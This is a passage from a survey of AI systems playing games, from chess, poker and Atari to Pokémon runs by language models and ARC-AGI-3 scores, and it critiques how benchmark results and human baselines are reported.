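Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating. If one player is rated d points below another, the lower-rated player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A player 400 points behind should score about 9% of the available points. The leading chess program, Stockfish, has passed 3700 points, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Elite human players are rated around 2800, though the scales for people and programs are not strictly comparable.

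In August 2025 Google and its data science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play each other. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess tournament, beating Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Chessdom reports that the models received the game as text, with no chess program to help them and no check on whether a move was legal. A chess program such as Stockfish considers only legal moves, but a language model can write any move, including one with a piece that is no longer on the board. A model's results therefore depend on both tracking the position and choosing good moves, and a rating based on results does not separate the two.

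By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, writes that the models, much like people, rely on pattern recognition instead of calculating millions of positions. Their written reasoning mentions familiar ideas such as king safety, but that is weak evidence of how they choose a move. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it does not show how well they would play against people.

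Queen, a small model from Princeton released in October 2026, shows how much a specialized component can add. It combines a language model with a network taken from a chess program, and it explains its moves in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for the whole system and 2987 for the chess network alone. By the formula above, Queen would score only about 16% against its own chess network. Without that network, the language model lost all 32 of its games and was rated 514. This rating is very rough, since a player who loses every game could be almost any amount weaker than the opposition. It is also weak evidence about the leading general-purpose models, which are far larger and did not learn to depend on a chess network.

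### General-purpose models at poker and Werewolf

The gap is easier to measure in poker, because researchers have tested language models against a superhuman program. Luck is the main difficulty, since a weak player can stay ahead for thousands of hands. The GTO Wizard Benchmark, built by Provost, Ilenic and colleagues for two-player Texas hold'em, uses a statistical method that removes much of the luck and so needs only a tenth as many hands. Results are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

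A specialized poker program beat Slumbot, the winner of a 2018 computer poker championship, by 19.4 (±4.1) big blinds per 100 hands. The same program beat GPT-5.3, at its highest effort setting, by 16 (±3). GPT-5.3, a general-purpose model, thus did about as well against this opponent as the 2018 champion did, but it was still well behind the best specialized program.

Other poker tests compare language models only with each other. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 got the highest rating. o3 won an earlier five-day event among nine chatbots. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, most of the models played reasonably but had trouble with bluffing, table position and basic arithmetic.

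Game Arena has also added Werewolf, a conversation game in which a group tries to identify the secret "werewolves" among them. Like Diplomacy, it rewards persuasion and spotting lies. The two Gemini 3 models led there too, partly by noticing when a player's votes did not match what the player had said. They again faced only other models. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap to specialized systems may have narrowed.

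### What a win shows about strategy

Ataraxos and DeepNash learned to bluff, hide information and give up material for a later advantage without studying people. Those skills are a large part of what people mean by strategy, but both systems learned them under conditions that are rare outside games.

The most important requirement for expert play is a large amount of fast practice. Ataraxos could play 163 million complete games against itself because the rules of Stratego are exact and a computer can apply them very quickly. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for other strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Companies deciding whether to enter a market and governments in a crisis have no such simulator. A business simulation or a wargame can stand in for one, but a strategy that wins in it may depend on the designers' assumptions about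 how customers or enemies behave. MuZero can learn without being given the rules, but it still has to practice in an environment that behaves like the real one.

The rules of a game also define success. A Stratego player wins by capturing the flag and never has to weigh that goal against others or question whether it is the right one. In a real negotiation, the parties may disagree about what is at stake, and can sometimes change it by bringing in a new issue or participant.

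The number of players also matters. In a two-player game with directly opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so a system can learn it without learning how people play. This is also why self-play worked well in StarCraft II and Dota 2, video games in which two sides compete. When players can gain by cooperating, a good strategy depends on what others expect, and Cicero needed records of human games to learn those expectations.

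A system can win without every skill that a game seems to require. Researchers chose Diplomacy because its best players are skilled negotiators, yet Cicero outscored most of its opponents while persuading people only half as often as human players did.

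## Video games played by systems trained on the game

Unlike chess, most video games keep moving while the player thinks. A player makes thousands of quick decisions, often with only part of the map in view, and may wait several minutes to find out whether an early one was right. Since 2019, systems trained on a single game have beaten champions at some of these games. They are mostly trained by reinforcement learning, usually with far more practice than any person gets, and many fail when the game changes slightly.

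### How practice becomes skill

At each step, the system receives the screen image or a list of facts about the game, such as each unit's position and health, and outputs an action, such as a joystick movement. The game returns the next screen and any change in the score, which serves as the reward. Training repeats this loop over many games, often with hundreds of copies of the game running at once.

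Many systems learn to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the training program moves the estimate toward

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" means the value of the best action a′ available there. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its value if γ is 0.99, and 90% if γ is 0.9999. A high γ lets a system connect an action with a distant result, but it also makes the estimates noisier, so the system needs more practice.

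### StarCraft II and Dota 2 in 2019

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and fight over a map they can only partly see. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment without human data, the system ended up weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent.

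AlphaStar then improved by playing in a "league" of 12 systems in training and many saved earlier versions, almost 900 in all. Some of the 12 trained only to find weaknesses in the main systems, which then had to learn to correct them. This reduced cycling, in which a system keeps adopting new strategies that lose to ones it used to beat. Cycling makes simple self-play unreliable in games like poker. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players on the European server.

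AlphaStar played the full game, but under some restrictions:

- It saw detail only through a movable camera view, as people do.
- It could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, and it acted about 110 milliseconds after seeing a frame.
- It played on four maps. The game's publisher had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used the four that remained instead of retraining.
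- It used anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part, so the test did not measure whether a regular opponent could learn to exploit it.

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls one "hero". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), describes OpenAI Five, which used a copy of the same network for each of its five heroes. It played 80% of its practice games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It earned rewards for winning and for things like collecting resources. After ten months of training, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019.

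OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, the rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

The Dota 2 games used only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five bought items according to hand-written rules. It also received all the visible information as data at every step, while a person has to click around the map to see it. It therefore beat the best team in the world at a reduced version of Dota 2. AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II but did not show that it could beat the very best players.

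A much simpler method has since worked in Generals.io, a smaller strategy game with a hidden map. A system trained without human games or a league beat the game's two strongest players. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. An untrained system playing at random almost never finds the enemy base, so Straka and colleagues started training with the two bases close together and gradually moved them apart. During two months on the public ladder in 2026, the system came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It trained for a week on four chips, while each of AlphaStar's 12 systems trained for 44 days on 32 chips. Much of that difference is due to Generals.io being a simpler game.

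### The Atari measure

Researchers have tested reinforcement learning on games for the Atari 2600 console for over a decade. Scores in one game may run to 20 and in another to a million, so they convert them to a common scale:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A normalized score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches the human baseline. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, random play earns 1.7 points and the human baseline is 30.5. DeepMind's Agent57 scored 790.4, so its normalized score is (790.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 2,740%.

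A high average score can hide failures in individual games. MuZero, which also plays Go and chess, had a mean human-normalized score of 5,662% across 57 Atari games but scored below the human baseline in six of them. In Venture it did no better than random play.

### Passing the human baseline on all 57 games

Agent57 was the first system to pass the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the benchmark (Badia, Piot and colleagues, *Agent57*, 2020). The games that earlier systems had failed to pass were hard for two main reasons. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before earning any points. In Skiing, each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the reward comes only at the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which actions were mistakes.

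Agent57 deals with rare rewards by adding a bonus for novelty:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty

Novelty is high when a screen differs from earlier ones in the same game, and higher still if it has also been rare across all of training. The system learns 32 ways of playing, each with its own β and γ. A separate program tracks which have recently earned the most points and chooses them more often, while still trying the others. In Skiing, this program quickly settled on a high γ.

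One network estimates future game reward and another estimates future novelty. Badia and colleagues used a simple test to show why separating them helps. A player wanders around a room, and the game ends when it picks up a coin. The player should go straight to the coin to earn points, but avoid it and explore to collect novelty. A single network had trouble learning both when the novelty bonus was large.

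Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion frames to pass it on Skiing, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. Its Skiing score of −4,203 was only slightly better than the human score of −4,337, and equals 101% on a normalized scale where the human score is 100%. The best possible score is −3,272.

### How good was the human player?

The human baseline for Atari games is a weak standard for claims of "superhuman" play. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes it as a professional's scores, while Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call it a beginner's. Both descriptions have some basis, because the player was a professional games tester who had only about two hours to practice each game.

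Toromanoff and colleagues put world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%, compared with 1,933% for Agent57. Rainbow, a leading system from 2017, had a median of about 200% against the usual baseline but only 4.2% when the researchers set the world record as 100%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) made the same objection to Agent57's "superhuman" label and also proposed using world records.

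Time limits explain little of the gap between AI systems and human world records. People set many of those records over several hours, while tests of AI systems usually stop after 30 minutes. The limit matters in easy games like Atlantis, where a good system never dies and its score mostly depends on how long it plays. But when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow's median only rose from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record. Agent57 showed that one method could beat a competent but little-practised person at all 57 games, which is a much lower standard than beating the best players.

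### From decades of play to two hours

Researchers have also tried to reduce how much practice a system needs, which they call improving its sample efficiency. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, which reached the human baseline with a 200th of Agent57's practice, or about 75 days of play per game. On Alien, MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion.

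A stricter test, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, similar to the human tester's practice time. It uses 26 games and leaves out those that need advanced exploration or memory. EfficientZero was the first system to beat the average human score on it, according to Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. It builds on MuZero and makes three changes:

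1. MuZero's model of the game learns only from rewards and from which moves and positions turn out well, which provides little information in two hours. EfficientZero also compares the model's predicted next state with the one it computes from the actual next screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step.
2. It predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, one can often see that a player will miss the ball without knowing exactly when the point will be lost.
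3. Old practice games reflect the choices of a weaker player, so EfficientZero uses its current model to recalculate how good the recorded positions were.

EfficientZero's median score was 109% of the human baseline. Its results were close to those of DQN, an influential 2015 system that needed 500 times as much play. But *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports that EfficientZero beat the human baseline in only 14 of the 26 games. That paper's own system, BBF, which relies on a larger network and does not look ahead, beat the baseline in 12.

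Later systems have not always improved on EfficientZero. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports that its system had a lower mean and median score than EfficientZero but did better than several other systems that learn a model of the game. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended EfficientZero to tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a simulated robot.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. They report the mean of the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of a few huge scores. On this measure, their system scored 96% of the human level, a single BBF network scored 84%, and a single network about five times as large scored 72%. To save computing power, they trained all the networks with fewer updates than BBF's best version, so the scores understate what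 the method can do.

| System | Practice per game | Games | Result against the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 (2020) | Up to 41 years | 57 | Above it in all 57 |
| MEME (2022) | About 75 days | 57 | Above it in all 57 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 26 | Mean 194%, median 109% |
| BBF (2023) | 2 hours | 26 | Above it in 12 games |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 2 hours | 26 | Mean 157%, median 71% |
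| Five averaged BBF networks (2026) | 2 hours | 26 | Mean of middle half 96% |

A system that learns from less play does not necessarily need less computing time. For the same two hours of play, the five averaged networks needed about eight times as much computing time as a single network.

The hardest games still take a great deal of practice. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested a system called Wayfarer on ten of them, with about 39 days of play on a single copy of each game. Wayfarer discovers skills, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, and can choose each one as a single action. In the detective game Private Eye, reaching an important gun takes about 600 correct decisions, and early in training Wayfarer learned a single skill that does it. Wayfarer's mean score was still only 54% of the human level. In Pitfall!, neither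 Wayfarer nor the systems compared with it scored above zero, though Agent57 had far exceeded the human score with much more practice.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI's Gran Turismo Sophy, which Wurman and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2022, learned to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving game. Racing requires fast, precise control and has rules of conduct that are hard to express as a score. Drivers must not gain an advantage by causing a collision, and in human races stewards often have to judge who was at fault.

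Sophy's reward added points for progress along the track and for overtaking. It subtracted points for leaving the track, hitting a wall or colliding with another car, with an extra penalty for running into the car in front. Heavy penalties produce a driver that gives way too easily, while light ones produce a driver that pushes others off the road.

In 2021, four cars driven by Sony AI's Sophy system raced twice against four of Japan's best Gran Turismo drivers. Each event had three races, with points for finishing positions. In July the human team won 86–70, although Sophy was faster when driving alone. Fast lap times were not enough to win against people who could block, overtake and recover from mistakes. Sony AI then enlarged the network and changed the rewards and practice opponents, and in October Sophy won 104–52.

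### The Minecraft diamond

In Minecraft, players explore a world made of blocks and build what they like. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and find a diamond deep underground. A system that acts at random almost never completes all these steps. If it had a one in ten chance of completing each of ten steps, it would complete all ten about once in ten billion attempts.

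OpenAI's VPT learned to play Minecraft from online videos, as Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers trained a labeling model on a small set of recordings that did. Labeling was fairly easy because the frames after an action usually reveal what the action was. The model then labeled the actions in a huge collection of videos, and VPT learned to imitate them. After further training, partly by reinforcement learning, VPT became the first system to craft diamond tools, which can take a skilled person more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

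DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), published in *Nature* in 2025, calls it the first algorithm to do so from scratch. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of the game, but it also trains on play predicted by that model, so it gets much more training from each minute of real play. The same settings worked on over 150 tasks. However, DreamerV3 had simpler controls than the mouse and keyboard VPT used, and it could break blocks faster than an ordinary player.

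Dreamer 4 did not practice in the real game at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three stages:

1. A model learned to predict the next frames from recorded games that included the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The system learned from the recordings which actions people took and which situations earned rewards.
3. It practiced inside the model, starting from recorded situations. Actions that turned out better than expected became more likely, and a penalty kept it from straying too far from human play.

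Dreamer 4 was the first system to get diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recordings, and it used a hundredth of VPT's data. This method could be useful where practice is slow or dangerous, as with robots, because it doesn't need an exact simulator, unlike Ataraxos's self-play. But these results only show that a system can get a diamond, which is much easier than getting one reliably.

### Reaction speed, precision and memorized moves

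A computer can win a video game by reacting faster or aiming better than a person, without a better strategy. Researchers have tried to measure or limit this advantage in several tests. OpenAI Five took 217 milliseconds on average to react, slightly less than the 250 typical of people. Sophy normally reacted in under 30 milliseconds. When Sony AI retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, it still set a superhuman lap time on the one track tested.

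AlphaStar was considerably weaker with a much lower limit on its actions, but a higher limit did not make it stronger. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that with more actions available, the system may have spent its training on fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies. A professional player judged the match conditions fair. Still, counting actions cannot make the comparison with human players exact, because a computer wastes fewer actions and can switch precisely between unrelated tasks.

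The original Atari games always respond the same way to the same actions, so a system can score well by memorizing a sequence. To prevent this, many researchers now use "sticky actions", where the game randomly repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. When Toromanoff and colleagues added this and two other restrictions, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%. Agent57's tests did not use sticky actions, so its scores may be somewhat too high.

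### Small changes to the game

Trained systems can also depend on details that a person would ignore. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. Some systems learned to locate the ball from that paddle's position, and played worse when researchers hid the paddle or changed how it moved.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed games to test whether trained systems relied on shortcuts. They made some games easier, stopping the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, and removing the enemies from Kangaroo. In others they changed only colors or moved objects by a few pixels. Across 17 games, every type of system they tested did significantly worse on the changed versions. Most of the changes did not make the games harder, so increased difficulty cannot explain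 the general drop.

The researchers also tested 128 people, each on one game. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, participants played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. People adapted far better than the AI systems. The comparison probably exaggerates the typical gap, though, because the researchers chose changes that gave most of the systems trouble.

Some systems were less fragile. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, still scored above the human baseline on average in the changed games. SCoBots, which receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels, lost about 20% of their score, the smallest drop of any system tested. Training on varied games may also help, and OpenAI Five's training randomly changed the heroes and items for this reason. But the team still had to adapt the system and keep training it whenever the rules changed, including eight days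 before the match with OG.

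## Video games played by general-purpose models

A general-purpose model such as Claude or Gemini can read the screen and has read about games in training, so it can play a game without any practice, unlike the systems that beat champions at Dota 2 and Gran Turismo. But it may take ten seconds or more to make each decision, and it can take in only a limited stretch of recent play at a time. Its results therefore depend a good deal on the harness, the software around the model.

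### How a language model plays Pokémon

Most of the evidence comes from the Pokémon role-playing games. The player explores towns, forests and caves, catches creatures and trains them in turn-based battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, and the game ends with a final series of battles. Little happens until the player presses a button, which suits a slow player, but the games are long and the player has to remember where things are.

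Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, published a harness of about 800 lines of code. Each turn has four steps:

1. The harness sends the model a screenshot and the model's own notes.
2. The model writes down what it sees and what it intends to do.
3. It outputs a short series of button presses, such as "up" five times, or rewrites its notes.
4. The harness presses the buttons in an emulator, a program that imitates the game console. When the picture stops changing, it takes a new screenshot.

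Every 20 turns, the model summarizes its progress and the harness deletes the older screenshots and messages. The summary and the model's notes are then its only record of earlier play, so a wrong note can mislead it for a long time. In an early trial, a small model noted that it could not move in any direction and relied on that note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

Other harnesses give the model much more help. According to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the one Gemini 2.5 Pro used for Pokémon Blue took facts from the game's memory. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* adds that the harness supplied a map in text form. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini checked the first's play for mistakes. Further copies with special instructions planned routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles.

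### From three badges to a finished game

The hours below come mainly from *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a forum discussion that followed the runs. The step counts for o3 and GPT-5 come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

| Model | Game | Help from the harness | Time or steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | Red | Game data, navigation tool | About 35,000 actions | Three badges |
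| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | Blue | Maps, route and puzzle tools | 816 hours, about 106,500 actions | Finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Improved version of the same | 406 hours, 36,801 actions | Finished |
| o3 (2025) | Red | Extensive | 388 hours, 18,184 steps | Finished |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Red | Extensive | 6,470 steps | Finished |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Later Gemini harness | About 424 hours | Finished |
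| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Red | Game data, navigation tool | Months | Stuck in the last cave |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) | Red | Same, plus zoom and saved screenshots | 325 hours | Finished |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | FireRed | Extensive | About 51 hours | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | FireRed | Screenshots only | Just over 50 hours | Finished |

An average person needs about 26 hours for Red and 30 for FireRed, so Opus 4.7 took over 12 times as long as a person, and Fable 5 about 1.7 times as long.

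Step counts are harder to compare than hours, because one step may be a single button press in one harness and a whole route in another. Developers also changed the harnesses. Gemini's developer added tools during the model's first run, and Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per step than earlier Claude models.

Some of the improvement clearly came from the models. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes how Opus 4.5 spent over 50,000 steps searching one office building, after reaching it in only 29,000. It kept ignoring the key it needed, which was lying on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps but stayed there for months because it couldn't find the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 spotted the switches without using its new zoom tool. Gemini models have also finished the game with progressively weaker harnesses.

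### What Fable 5 remembered

Anthropic said that Fable 5 finished FireRed without maps, navigation aids or extra game data, but it did not publish the harness, the cost or the number of attempts. Hu therefore tried to repeat the run under conditions at least as strict, using a Chinese fan translation of the game that kept running while the model thought. Fable 5 took 1,785 turns to win the first badge, and reaching that point cost $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, about a tenth of the way through the main story. Hu's run supports Anthropic's claim that the model can play from screenshots, but does not independently confirm that it can finish the game.

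The model's written reasoning showed that it was also relying on memory. At turn 78, it noted that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in another city, 141 turns before the game mentioned the parcel. Hu had told the model not to use remembered knowledge of Pokémon, but an instruction does not remove what a model learned in training.

To see how much this knowledge was worth, Hu gave Fable 5 a fan-made game released in January 2026, with the same harness and the same limit of 2,000 turns. *The Brave Wanderer* compares the two runs:

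| | FireRed | Unfamiliar fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Time the model took | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Model's time as a multiple of a person's | 2.3–2.7 | 9–13 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's writing | 264 | 905 |

In the unfamiliar fan-made game, the model walked past a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures. When a task later required it to go there, it failed to recognize the Center as the building it had passed. This game also has more confusing maps, and Hu ran each game only once, so lack of prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

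*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) found the same pattern with a different model and harness. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed several milestones in Pokémon Red but never left the first town of the fan-made Pokémon Brown. Prior knowledge does not guarantee progress, though. In Pokémon Crystal, an official game with plenty of online guides, Fable 5 failed to get past an early road in 763 turns. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu reports that the model played Sapphire, also an official game, faster than FireRed.

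### The PokéAgent Challenge

Gemini's and Claude's runs used different games, harnesses and ways of counting, so nobody could tell whether Gemini's were better because of the model or the software around it. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They described each system by how it represents the game, its tools, how it stores memories, the feedback it gets and whether its developers trained it further. They then ran five models in one harness, and also ran models in other harnesses.

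In a 2025 competition, AI systems had to play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones on the way. The game kept running while a system worked out its next move, so slow reasoning used up time. Of the 22 teams that submitted valid entries, six completed the route.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner tested | 18 min |
| Winning entry, Heatz | 40 min |
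| Average human player | 1 h 22 min |
| Best entry that relied on a language model to play | 1 h 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organizers' harness, average | 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness, range | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

Without a harness, the leading models of the time completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations. Harnesses designed for programming, such as Claude Code, also worked badly, even with models that succeeded in the organizers' harness. The models often lost track of their progress.

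The Heatz team used a language model to divide the route into smaller goals and write a program for each, rather than to choose every move. The team then trained neural networks to imitate those programs and improved the networks by reinforcement learning. The resulting system played about twice as fast as an average person, but it was trained for the game, so its time does not show what a general-purpose model can do alone.

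Comparing models' speed with the human record is stricter than checking only whether they reach a goal. In Pokémon Blue, Claude Opus 5 won the first badge in 160,021 game frames, about four times the human world record of around 40,435, according to *SpeedrunBench* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 also won the badge, but took about seven and twelve times as many frames as the record, respectively.

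### Pokémon battles against people

The challenge's other track consisted of battles on Pokémon Showdown, a site where people compete with teams they design. A player usually has about nine possible actions per turn and cannot see all of the opponent's team. Both sides choose at the same time, and chance affects the outcome.

Karten and colleagues trained specialized systems on over 4 million records of human play and 18 million generated by AI systems. On the site's public ranking, the strongest systems were competitive with top human players but not clearly better. Language models did much worse than these systems, even when the harness described the battle in text and helped them search ahead. Weaker models would make a small mistake and then a string of larger ones, losing battles they could still have won.

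The researchers also compared 16 models' battle results with their scores on 49 other benchmarks, which were only a weak guide to who would win. On a scale where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, the closest match was 0.77 and the average strength of the relationship was 0.45. The researchers called battling nearly unrelated to what the other benchmarks measure, which somewhat overstates the difference.

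### VideoGameBench and SIMA 2

VideoGameBench (2025) tests whether a model can finish older commercial video games using only the screen, without maps or other game-specific tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing an average of 0.48% of each game, or 1.6% in a version that pauses while the model thinks, according to OpenCV. In nine of the ten games, no model reached the first checkpoint. Many failures were basic, such as misjudging where to click. Pausing helped only a little, so slow reactions were not the main problem.

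People finish these games for fun, but the benchmark scores models by how much of each game they complete, not against a group of human players. The 0.48% score is also out of date for current models. The models tested in 2025 completed less than 1% of Pokémon Crystal, and a year later Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed. But finishing one Pokémon game doesn't show how a model would score on the whole benchmark, which includes games that demand quick reactions.

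For SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, Google DeepMind further trained a Gemini model on play in many 3D games so that it could follow instructions such as "find a campfire" using the picture on the screen and keyboard and mouse controls. The first SIMA had completed 31% of tasks, compared with 71% for people, and DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first version's success rate. SIMA 2 also did better than its predecessor in games left out of its training, such as the Viking survival game ASKA. DeepMind acknowledged that it still had trouble with long tasks and could remember only a short period of play. SIMA 2 was also given instructions to follow, which is easier than working out the goal in an unfamiliar world.

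### ARC-AGI-3

In the small games of ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the goal themselves. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. A player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes between moves. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the controls work, and later ones combine the rules the player has learned.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes games designed to keep prior knowledge from helping. They contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". The designers also compared the programs needed to solve different games, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

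A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with the human baseline, which is the median among first-time players who completed the level. According to *VISTA*, a model that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level, one that uses fewer actions can get up to 115%, and one that uses more gets partial credit. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. A model's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completes.

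People solved every game, but some participants did not solve them all. The baseline excludes those who failed a level, so an ordinary participant would probably score below 100%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

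ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
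| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with better memory and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

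The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepts general settings that are available to all users and were not developed for the test, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test's format. By that standard, the 99.9% achieved with the better harness is a legitimate score for the model and its usual software together, which keep a train of thought between moves, as people do.

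By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The models probably ran with their companies' own memory features, since GPT-6's score on the same list, 99.95%, matches its Provider Adapter result.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not reach these scores by trying everything. However, the action count does not include thinking, and a full run of the test cost over $17,000.

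### Poor vision and memory, or slow learning?

One explanation for the earlier failures is that models could reason well enough but could not see the screen clearly or remember what they had done. If so, better vision and memory should fix most of the problem. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses provide strong evidence on memory, because the same model played the same games in both. For vision, *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with short pieces of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, while leading models at the time scored between below 1% and a few percent on the originals. Some of the puzzles depend on space and shape, so the text versions were not exact copies, and removing the pictures may also have made the reasoning easier.

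Opus 4.6 spent months in the last cave of Pokémon Red, a failure that is harder to classify. Viewers of the run reported that the model sometimes noticed the switches, and even guessed what they were, but usually dismissed them as decoration. If they are right, the model failed to use what it saw, whereas a person looking for somewhere to push a boulder would probably try the one tile that looks different.

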